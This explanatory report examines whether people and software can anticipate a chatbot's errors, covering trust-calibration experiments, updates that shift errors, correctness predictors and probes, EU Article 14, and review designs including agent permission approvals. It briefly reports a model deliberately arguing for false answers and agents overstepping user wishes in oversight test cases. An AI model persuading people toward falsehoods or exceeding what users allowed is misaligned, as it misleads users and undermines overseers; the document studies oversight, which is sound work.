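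Even with feedback, participants learned how often the assistant was right overall, but not which questions it would get wrong. Those who had seen it answer four questions correctly were more likely to accept its wrong fifth answer than those who had no feedback (67% versus 38%). The experiment is an extreme case, because the model was deliberately arguing for false answers and its record covered only four conversations. Four wrong answers out of four should be unusually easy to notice, but a model that is trying to persuade may be unusually good at hiding them.

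Jones and colleagues argue that prompt, clear feedback is rare outside experiments. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know themselves. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some questions never get a definite answer. A caseworker who sends out a wrong deadline may not hear from the tenant again.

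An experiment led by Aalto University in Finland suggests that people's expectations can even get worse with use. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the US law school entrance test with help from GPT-4o. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had got 16.5. A large group who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5, so the chatbot probably helped. GPT-4o alone scored 13.7, slightly better than the people using it.

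Before they started, participants guessed on average that the chatbot would solve 16.5 of the 20 problems on its own. After working through all of them with it, they raised their average estimate to 17.7, which was further from the truth. These averages include some impossible guesses above 20, but estimates also rose in the groups whose answers look normal. Participants got no feedback on which answers were right, so they may have assumed that fluent, plausible solutions were correct.

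Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.62. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, which gave them little chance to notice a contradiction.

There is only thin evidence that people with higher AI literacy were more overconfident, although the university's announcement emphasizes this. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to rate their own AI literacy on three scales, and only self-rated technical understanding was clearly related to overestimation. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. Literacy was unrelated to how well participants could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. This is consistent with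 He and colleagues' finding that frequent AI users predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than other people.

Results from twenty problems in one sitting may not hold over months of use, but few studies follow users for longer than a single session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure trust calibration immediately after people use a system. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which ran over several sessions, participants in every condition rated a chatbot as increasingly competent and useful. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people over three rounds, suggests that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to verify its work.

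Growing trust can be justified, since people may discover that a chatbot is better than they thought. They can also trust it more while staying aware of its faults, as logistics professionals did in a field study that *Open Questions* describes. But trust and awareness of faults are general impressions rather than predictions of particular mistakes.

### When an update moves the errors

A person who learns where a model fails may have to start again when its developer updates it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

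Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the game work out the right answer, but they earned nothing for doing so. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its errors followed a visible pattern, such as failing on blue squares. A player who always accepted its advice would break even on average, so players could make money only by learning the pattern.

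Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. The table shows what a player would earn from 100 objects under the game's payoffs if they kept avoiding only blue squares and all the new errors were on objects they trusted.

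| Marvin's errors | Accuracy | Accepted: right | Accepted: wrong | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 blue squares (before the update) | 80% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| 15 small blue squares | 85% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| 15 large red circles | 85% | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |

In the game, updates that introduced no new errors improved players' results. Updates that introduced new errors left players worse off than if Marvin had never improved, because the players had to learn a new rule.

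Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

answers that both versions get right ÷ answers that the old version gets right

The red-circle update scores 65 ÷ 80, or 0.81. Real updates can score much lower. The researchers used 5,000 examples instead of 200 to retrain simple programs that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and hospital deaths. The programs became more accurate, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

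These were small programs, and no published experiment seems to have measured how an update to a current chatbot affects people's ability to predict its mistakes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) lists software updates among the influences on trust that still need long-term study. The closest recent evidence is about people's opinions of updates. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analyzed 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and found a backlash after OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1. People notice some updates, but their complaints about a new model don't show whether they know which questions the model now gets wrong.

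Rahimzadeh and colleagues also point out that companies can change a chatbot's model, features and safety rules without changing its name. Marvin's players saw a payoff after every object, so they could notice that something had changed, and their performance eventually stabilized again. A chatbot user who rarely learns which answers were wrong could keep guarding against the old errors long after different ones had replaced them.

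## Can software predict a chatbot's mistakes better than people can?

A correctness predictor is a program that estimates the probability that a chatbot's answer is right, either before or after the chatbot gives it. It can use the chatbot's own confidence, how consistently the chatbot answers the same question, or a record of which past answers were right and wrong. That record can cover thousands of answers, more than a person could remember.

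### Asking the chatbot how sure it is

The simplest method is to have the chatbot state its confidence as a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, so their figures were too high where mistakes were most common. In one test, they guessed the age at which someone would die. Their average confidence that a guess was within a year of the right age was 34%, but the actual chance was about 10%. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test than the other six (average calibration errors of 0.037 and 0.150).

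A model's internal probabilities can be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model stated more than 80% confidence whether its answer was right or wrong. The internal probabilities of the chosen answers were also high, but they exceeded 80% significantly more often when the answer was right. Other self-ratings may help too. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) combined stated confidence with other self-ratings and found that a model's rating of the effort a question required improved the prediction of failures the most.

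### Asking again

Software can also ask a chatbot the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing and use the largest group's share of the answers as a confidence score. If the housing charity's chatbot gives a 28-day deadline in six runs out of ten, that answer scores 60%. But a wrong answer scores 100% if the chatbot gives it every time, as two chatbots did with the draped bicycle.

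Pawitan and Holmes (2024) used a related signal in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, testing whether a model keeps its answer when asked to reconsider. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) cite that study in *PredictaBoard* as evidence that confidence signals agree poorly with one another and only partly indicate whether an answer is right.

### Learning from a record of graded answers

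In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to predict whether eight language models had answered MMLU questions correctly. A grading model with access to the correct answers first marked each response right or wrong. Qwen3-8B then received the question, the name of the model that had answered and its full response, and learned to produce the grade as "yes" or "no". The researchers used about 10,000 training examples for each of the eight models.

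For a new answer, the predictor outputs its estimated probability of "yes". An organization can choose a threshold and send every answer that scores below it to a person. Suppose a predictor gives the charity's 100 drafts the same forecasts as Carla, 95% for 80 drafts and 70% for the other 20. With a threshold of 80%, caseworkers would check the 20 low-scoring drafts, and the other 80 would go out with four errors among them. The accuracy of those 80 drafts would be 95%, not the 80% used as the threshold.

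The table compares this general predictor with each model's own confidence, which is the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was right. Accuracy is the share of answers that the predictor correctly classified as right or wrong. The predictor's training data included answers from Llama 3 70B but none from the other two models.

| Model | Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
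| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | Own confidence | 79.8% | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama 3 70B | General predictor | 82.2% | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | Own confidence | 68.2% | 0.042 | 0.643 |
| Phi-3-mini | General predictor | 80.0% | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | Own confidence | 87.0% | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3-32B | General predictor | 87.1% | 0.029 | 0.877 |

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures. Llama got 78.3% of the questions right, so a program that always predicted success would have been about 78% accurate. The predictor's 82.2% is only about four points higher, but the increase in AUC from 0.584 to 0.849 is large. If the scores followed bell curves as before, a caseworker who checked the 20 drafts with the lowest scores would find about three of the ten bad drafts at an AUC of 0.584 and about seven at 0.849.

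Measured by AUC, the predictor hardly improved on Qwen3-32B's own confidence, though it was better calibrated. Qwen3-32B is a reasoning model and the most accurate of the three, so a separate predictor may add less for stronger models, but one model is not enough to establish that.

The general predictor, trained on several models' records, had an AUC on average 0.041 higher than predictors trained on one model each, partly because different models tend to fail on the same questions.

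### Predicting from the question alone

Xiao and colleagues trained versions of their predictor that saw only the question, which is closer to human anticipation than detecting mistakes in an answer already given. In one comparison, the general predictor was about 72% accurate with the question alone and 79% accurate when it also saw which option the model had chosen. Seeing the full response helped further, because the wording can hint at whether the answer is right. A model that writes "I believe the answer is 4" may be less likely to be right than one that just writes "4".

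PredictaBoard tests only predictors that don't see the answer. It scores a model and its predictor as a pair, since a model that always failed would be perfectly predictable but useless. The user picks a tolerable error rate, such as 10%, and the pair's score is the share of questions the predictor can let through while keeping errors below that rate. A less accurate model can therefore score higher if its failures are easier to predict.

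Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 models with 12 simple predictors and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most AUCs were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a few were near 0.7. The pairs' scores dropped sharply when the tolerable error rate fell from 20% to 10%, and were close to zero for rates below 5%. But the predictors used only numerical summaries of the question's text, and Pacchiardi and colleagues offer them as a baseline for others to beat.

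Predictors with access to a model's internal activity can do better. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded models' activations after the models had read a question but before they wrote anything. The researchers then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the answer would be right. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of knowledge questions and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did.

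For programming tasks, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for a similar probe. Predicting from the length of the task description alone gave 0.657, so the probe's score may partly reflect the difficulty of long tasks rather than insight into the model. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

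### Can models foresee their own failures?

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed language models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult the questions would be for students. The researchers then checked whether each model made more mistakes on the questions it had rated as harder. The Decoder's article on the study, *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*, reported that the models' self-assessments were barely better than chance and that even GPT-5 couldn't reliably predict which tasks it would fail, but the study didn't ask models to predict their own failures.

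The AUC was around 0.55 for most models, but GPT-5's was 0.67 overall and 0.73 on an English reading test. GPT-5's results are modest but clearly better than chance. They also address a different question, because a model could correctly judge that students would struggle with something the model can do easily.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast.

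In a second experiment, models could accept or decline each of nine tasks in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. On average, they could solve half the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept far fewer tasks and made more money, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. The models that earned more did so mainly by becoming more cautious, and they improved little at telling which tasks they could solve. People who received feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiment likewise learned how much to rely on an assistant overall, but not which answers to doubt.

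*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found the same overconfidence in GLM-5.2, a leading open model from 2026, on tasks that involve operating a computer through typed commands. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its own by 38 and 41. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Nobody seems to have published the same measurements for the leading closed models of late 2026.

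Chatbots don't reliably estimate their own scores more accurately after attempting a task. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after several tasks. One task was to identify 20 quick sketches. People's estimates were off by an average of 2.95 sketches beforehand and 2.36 afterwards, while ChatGPT's error grew from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch on average, but its estimate rose from 10 beforehand to 14 afterwards.

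In the full results, Claude Haiku's estimates became more accurate in both quizzes it took, and Claude Sonnet's did in one of the two. People's estimates clearly improved only in the sketching game. The university's announcement, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel), nonetheless says that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations.

A model also seems to have no advantage in predicting its own failures. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, its predictions were 77.6% accurate. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was 78.2% accurate. Neither beat always predicting success, which would be about 78% accurate, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found something similar for behavior in general. Given the same records of models'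 past behavior, a separate model predicted their behavior better than the models themselves did (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19).

### People and software on the same questions

There seems to be no published experiment in which people and a correctness predictor forecast the same chatbot's success on the same questions before seeing its answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest this comparison as future work. Until someone runs it, nobody can say whether people or software predict a chatbot's mistakes better. An AUC of 0.7 on MMLU-Pro, for instance, can't be compared with people's forecasts of ChatGPT's answers to school math questions, because both the questions and the models differ.

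Cash and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same trivia questions and had each rate their confidence in their own answers. People's confidence was no better than chance at separating their right answers from their wrong ones (an AUC of 0.50), and the chatbots' AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Because people rated only their own answers, the study doesn't show how well they would have judged the chatbots'.

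The closest comparison between software and people is on detecting mistakes in answers already given, rather than predicting them. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people who read the answers did. But those people were members of the public, and a specialist who can check a source might do better.

### New questions, changed models and shared errors

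A predictor can lose its calibration on a new kind of question. Xiao and colleagues tested their MMLU-trained predictor on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Its AUC was 0.896, as good as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. It still ranked the answers well, but a threshold chosen for MMLU could have let through more errors than intended. Adjusting the probabilities with 5% of the new data reduced the calibration error to 0.031, but this required roughly 700 graded answers, which a small charity might struggle to produce.

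Predictors that see only the question may have more trouble with new kinds of questions. When Pacchiardi and colleagues tested predictors trained on MMLU-Pro on the reasoning puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard, the predictors could accept fewer questions at a given error rate, and the best pairs of chatbot and predictor changed.

Changes to the chatbot can also make a predictor less useful. The general predictor worked well on two models that weren't in its training data, but *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a probe's forecasts, made before the model starts writing, got worse when the model reasoned for longer. The model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because more of the outcome depends on reasoning that happens after the forecast.

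Errors that the predictor shares with the chatbot are harder to fix. A predictor that reads answers relies partly on its own knowledge, so it is likely to approve a false claim it would have made itself. Shared errors seem to be common. On Cash and colleagues' trivia questions, most pairs of chatbots tended to miss the same ones, with correlations of up to 0.82, while people's errors followed a different pattern.

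Suppose a chatbot makes 100 errors, and the model used to predict them would have made 50 of the same errors. If the predictor flags 80% of the errors it wouldn't have made and 10% of those it would have, it catches 45 in total. A reviewer who reads only flagged answers will miss the other 55, including 45 that both models would make.

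## What do the findings mean for the design of human oversight?

An organization that wants people to catch a chatbot's mistakes has to decide which answers those people will check and what help they will get. Laws on human oversight mostly don't specify either. They require that someone can understand and overrule the system, on the assumption that this person will notice when something is wrong.

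### What the EU's rules assume

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who qualifies for public benefits. A chatbot isn't high-risk in itself, but it can become part of a high-risk system, for instance if an employer uses it to rank candidates. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

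As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed it and the other high-risk rules in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

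An overseer could satisfy much of Article 14 and still catch few mistakes. Ana gave each of the housing charity's questions a 90% chance of a correct answer. She understood the chatbot's limitations in one sense, but she couldn't tell which ten drafts were wrong. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. In the Pakistani trial, physicians trained in AI literacy still did much worse when the AI's suggestions were flawed.

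The wording also puts the duty on the system's provider. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses how the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Enabling awareness is easier to document than the share of errors that overseers catch, which depends heavily on how the organization using the system sets up the overseers' work.

### Can people do the job at all?

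In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that most of them assign people a task they can't perform. People defer to bad advice, override good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly, and Green found little evidence that explanations or training fix this. If so, the overseer's presence makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame when the system causes harm.

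Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

The best reply is that oversight fails when organizations design it badly, and they can design it better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that organizations assign to trained people, often in several layers. In one example, software looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the software's performance. A compliance officer can use patients' reports to demand that the developer retrain it. If the first radiologist misses an error, someone else can still get its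 cause fixed.

Gaube and colleagues would judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three ways it can succeed, from easiest to hardest: people take over when the system fails, they detect its errors, or they and the system together outperform either alone. An organization that can't achieve the third may still achieve the first.

They offer a framework but no trial showing that layered oversight catches more errors. They also accept that effective oversight is sometimes impossible. They therefore disagree with Green less than it first appears, since both sides want evidence that a particular arrangement works. The remaining dispute is about what should happen without that evidence. Green would not let the agency adopt the system, whereas Article 14 lets a provider proceed with a design that should enable people to oversee it.

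People's ability to catch chatbot mistakes depends on the task. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, people rarely accepted a wrong answer to an easy addition, but did much worse with the populations of obscure cities. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over themselves and the willingness to make the effort. These conditions are more useful than a general claim that people can't oversee chatbots, because they help identify what a particular overseer lacks. A stop button gives a caseworker the power to change the outcome, but it doesn't help one who can't tell that a deadline is wrong, or one whose manager counts only how many letters go out.

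### How many errors does review correct?

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers have time to check 200. The number of errors they correct is

errors × share of errors in the checked set × detection rate.

The detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers notice and fix in the answers they check. The table assumes it is 70%.

| Which 200 answers reviewers check | Share of errors in the checked set | Errors corrected |
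| --- | --- | --- |
| A random selection | 20% | 7 |
| The riskiest according to a fairly good ranking | 60% | 21 |
| A selection based on perfect anticipation | 100% | 35 |
| The hardest-looking, when errors are mostly on easy questions | 10% | 3.5 |

With random checks, even reviewers who caught every error they saw would correct only ten of the 50, because the other 40 are in answers nobody checks. Better anticipation could help more than better detection here, since directing checks to the answers with errors could increase the number of corrections fivefold. But physicians dealt with only about a third of the errors planted in AI-written messages. At that rate, reviewers would correct only about 17 of the 50 errors even if they anticipated every one.

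In the last row, reviewers assume that the chatbot struggles where people do. Only five of the 50 errors are among the 200 questions that look hardest, so checking 200 answers at random would cover twice as many errors on average. The difference in errors corrected could be even larger, because reviewers can often catch mistakes on easy questions. If they catch 90% of the errors they check on easy-looking questions and 40% on hard-looking ones, they would correct two errors by checking the hard-looking answers and an average of 8.5 by checking at random.

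Reviewers still have reason to check hard questions, even if most errors are on easy ones. Easy questions can account for most errors simply because most questions are easy. If 900 easy questions have a 3% error rate and 100 hard ones have a 23% error rate, 27 of the 50 errors are on easy questions. Yet if reviewers check all the hard questions and a random 100 of the easy ones, the answers they check will include 26 errors on average, compared with ten if they choose all 200 at random. Focusing on hard questions would do worse than random checks only if the chatbot's error rate were lower on hard questions than on easy ones.

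Zhou and colleagues found that their models' error rates rose with difficulty. For the math problems that Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5, the error rate did not change with difficulty, so checking the hard ones would have been no better than checking at random. A chatbot is most likely to have a lower error rate on hard-looking questions when it has a weakness that people don't share, such as counting objects in pictures, or when staff already keep the hardest questions for themselves. An organization can find out which pattern applies only by grading some answers to easy-looking questions too.

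### What each design choice could gain

The next table applies several design choices to the same example, starting from random checks. The sizes of the changes are assumptions, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Design choice | What changes | Errors left out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random checks only | Nothing | 43 |
| Software chooses what to check | 60% of errors are in the checked set | 29 |
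| Tools make errors easier to see | Detection rises from 70% to 90% | 41 |
| Tools make checking twice as fast | Reviewers check 400 answers | 36 |
| The chatbot abstains | It declines 60 questions, 20 of which it would have got wrong | 27, plus any errors people make on the 60 |
| Reviewers answer before seeing the output | Detection rises to 90%, but reviewers cover only 100 answers | 45.5 |

Software that predicts which answers are wrong increases the share of errors that people check. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves, it needs an AUC of about 0.80 to put 60% of the errors among the 200 answers it rates riskiest. The table below shows the same calculation for AUCs that researchers have measured.

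| Source of the ranking | AUC | Errors among the 200 checked | Errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People reading ordinary explanations (Steyvers and colleagues) | 0.59 | 15 | 10 |
| Better question-only predictors (Pacchiardi and colleagues) | 0.70 | 22 | 15 |
| General predictor for Llama 3 70B (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.85 | 35 | 24 |

The AUCs come from different models and questions, so they aren't directly comparable. None of these studies measured how many errors reviewers corrected. The closest evidence that flags help professionals is the trial in which traffic-light flags raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

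A good ranking might also help reviewers detect errors. Of the 200 answers ranked riskiest, 15% would be wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, and people searching for targets miss a smaller share of them when they are more common. But reviewers could come to treat unflagged answers as approved, even though 20 of the 50 errors would be among them.

### Why keep some random checks?

Random audits catch few of the errors in any one batch, but they include answers nobody suspects, so they can reveal that the ranking gives low priority to answers that contain errors. Reviewers who check only the answers a predictor flags will never learn about the errors it shares with the chatbot.

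Reviewers can keep a few random checks and still correct almost as many errors. If reviewers with the fairly good ranking used 160 checks on the riskiest answers and 40 on a random sample of the rest, they would correct about 19.5 errors, compared with 21 if all 200 checks went to the riskiest answers. Over ten such batches, the random checks would find about eight errors that the ranking had missed. That is too few to describe a subtle failure pattern, but enough to notice if most of them involved, say, dates in scanned letters.

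A random sample also shows roughly how often the chatbot is wrong, if the organization corrects for the errors reviewers miss. If reviewers find seven errors in 200 random answers and their detection rate is 70%, the best estimate is ten errors, or 5%. The true rate could easily be half that or nearly double it. Without knowing the detection rate, the organization would put the error rate at 3.5%, or even lower if its reviewers were less attentive.

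To estimate the detection rate, managers can slip in a few answers they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Researchers used this method in most of the experiments on professionals, and it would test an organization's own reviewers on its own work. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches an eviction deadline of 2,000 days may still miss one that is a week too short.

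### Making mistakes easier to catch

Tools for checking can raise the detection rate, the number of answers reviewers can check, or both. The clearest numbers in the experiments already described come from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which adding sources to an answer without an explanation raised the share of wrong answers people didn't accept from 21.8% to 31.8%. In the example with random checks, that increase would mean correcting about 3.2 errors instead of 2.2, if people could supply the right answer whenever they rejected a wrong one.

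Most participants never opened a source, so showing the relevant sentence next to the claim may be more useful than linking to it. For the housing charity, the display could put the rule on notice periods beside the deadline in the draft, so that a caseworker would compare two numbers instead of having to remember the law. This helps only if the display shows the right rule, and the chatbot may have chosen the wrong one.

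Adding a second reviewer can also raise detection. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. If two people each independently catch 70% of errors, together they catch 91%. But when time is limited, they can correct more errors by checking different answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, two people checking the same 100 random answers would correct about 4.6 errors, while two people checking 100 different answers each would correct seven. Double checks make sense where every answer needs checking because a single mistake could do serious harm.

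### Letting the chatbot decline

Abstention reduces the first term in the formula, the number of wrong answers. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes a version in which software estimates the model's confidence in each answer, then replaces any answer below a threshold, such as 80%, with "I don't know". Moros-Daval also wants to account for how hard people find each question. The aim is a "safe operating area" of simple questions where users get either a right answer or "I don't know". The models Zhou and colleagues studied had no such area.

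If a chatbot either answered easy questions correctly or declined to answer them, reviewers could check the hard-looking answers and safely skip the easy ones. Moros-Daval presents this approach as work in progress, illustrates it with a LLaMA model doing addition at several thresholds, and doesn't measure its effect on reviewers.

When a chatbot declines a question, a person has to answer it. In the example, people have time for 200 checks, and answering a question takes as long as one check. The chatbot declines 60 questions, which leaves people time to check 140 of the other 940 answers, chosen at random. About 27 of the chatbot's errors get through. If people get 10% of the declined questions wrong, they add six more errors, for a total of about 33.

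The same confidence scores could instead rank the answers for review. A predictor that finds 20 errors in the 60 riskiest answers has an AUC of about 0.85. At that AUC, the 200 riskiest answers would include 35 errors.

| Detection rate | Errors left if the scores rank answers for review | Errors left if the chatbot abstains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 26 | 33 |
| 33% | 38 | 34 |

Ranking is better when reviewers are good at spotting mistakes, because they keep the chatbot's right answers and fix most of the wrong ones. Abstention is better when reviewers are poor at it, because they never see a plausible wrong answer that could mislead them. The physicians who sent out flawed drafts unedited might have written a correct reply if they had started without a draft.

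### When people make the result worse

The formula counts the errors that reviewers fix but leaves out the right answers that they change to wrong ones. With random checks, reviewers see 190 right answers and ten wrong ones. If they spoil 5% of the right answers, they introduce 9.5 errors and correct seven, so the organization would have been better off without reviewers. With the fairly good ranking, they would introduce 8.5 errors and correct 21. Anticipating errors therefore also protects right answers, because fewer of them go to reviewers who might spoil them.

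This helps explain the results of a large review of experiments on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The loss occurred on tasks that involved making a decision, and combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something.

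Adding the AI tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

The second pattern is worrying for oversight because chatbots now outperform most people on many of the tasks they do. It fits Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, in which people using GPT-4o scored slightly lower than GPT-4o alone. But comparing a combination with the better of the person and the AI alone sets a demanding standard. Combinations generally outperformed people working alone, and that is the relevant comparison for a hospital that would never let the software decide by itself.

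Most of the experiments in the review had people look at every case and make the final decision. Someone who checks only a selected 20% of answers against a source has fewer chances to make the results worse. The review can't show whether this kind of oversight works better than a chatbot alone, and its experiments ended before most people had used a chatbot at work.

More recent evidence shows that people can improve accuracy even when working with capable models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI were more accurate than people alone or AI alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. Adding a single AI model to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding a person to a group of models.

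The cases were written descriptions rather than real patients. More importantly for reviewers, the benefit of combining diagnoses depends on people making their own. A physician who starts from the chatbot's suggestion may repeat its mistake, and combining the two opinions would then help little.

### Should reviewers answer first?

Having people answer before they see the chatbot's output would keep their judgment independent. Suppose a reviewer who is right 90% of the time answers 200 random questions, and the chatbot is right on 95% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer will be right on nine of the chatbot's ten errors and wrong on 19 questions that the chatbot got right. Roughly a third of the 28 or so disagreements will then be the chatbot's mistakes. Each disagreement gives the reviewer a reason to look up the answer, which skimming a fluent draft would not.

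Answering first takes longer than checking. If it takes twice as long, the reviewer covers 100 questions and corrects at most 4.5 errors, fewer than the seven corrected by ordinary checks with a 70% detection rate. If the detection rate were 33%, ordinary checks would correct only 3.3 errors, and answering first would be worth the extra time. It would make most sense for a small number of serious decisions, such as a diagnosis, or for cases that software has already flagged. The Max Planck results support the value of independent answers, but they don't show how reviewers choose between their own answer and the chatbot's.

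### Agents that ask permission

Many chatbots now also work as agents, which can take actions such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Agents often ask the user to approve an action before they take it. If they ask every time, a person checks every action before it can do harm. In the formula, the share of errors in the checked set is then 100%, so oversight depends entirely on whether the person notices the errors.

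*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

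The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. If 100 of 10,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 9,900, or 99% of the total.

| | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful user | 90 of 100 | 210 of 9,900 | 97% |
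| User who rejects at random | 3 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 97% |

Both users approve 97% of requests, but one catches 30 times as many dangerous ones, so a high approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer isn't paying attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from OpenAI, whose software for reviewing its programming agent approved 99.1% of real requests but denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent overstepped what the user wanted.

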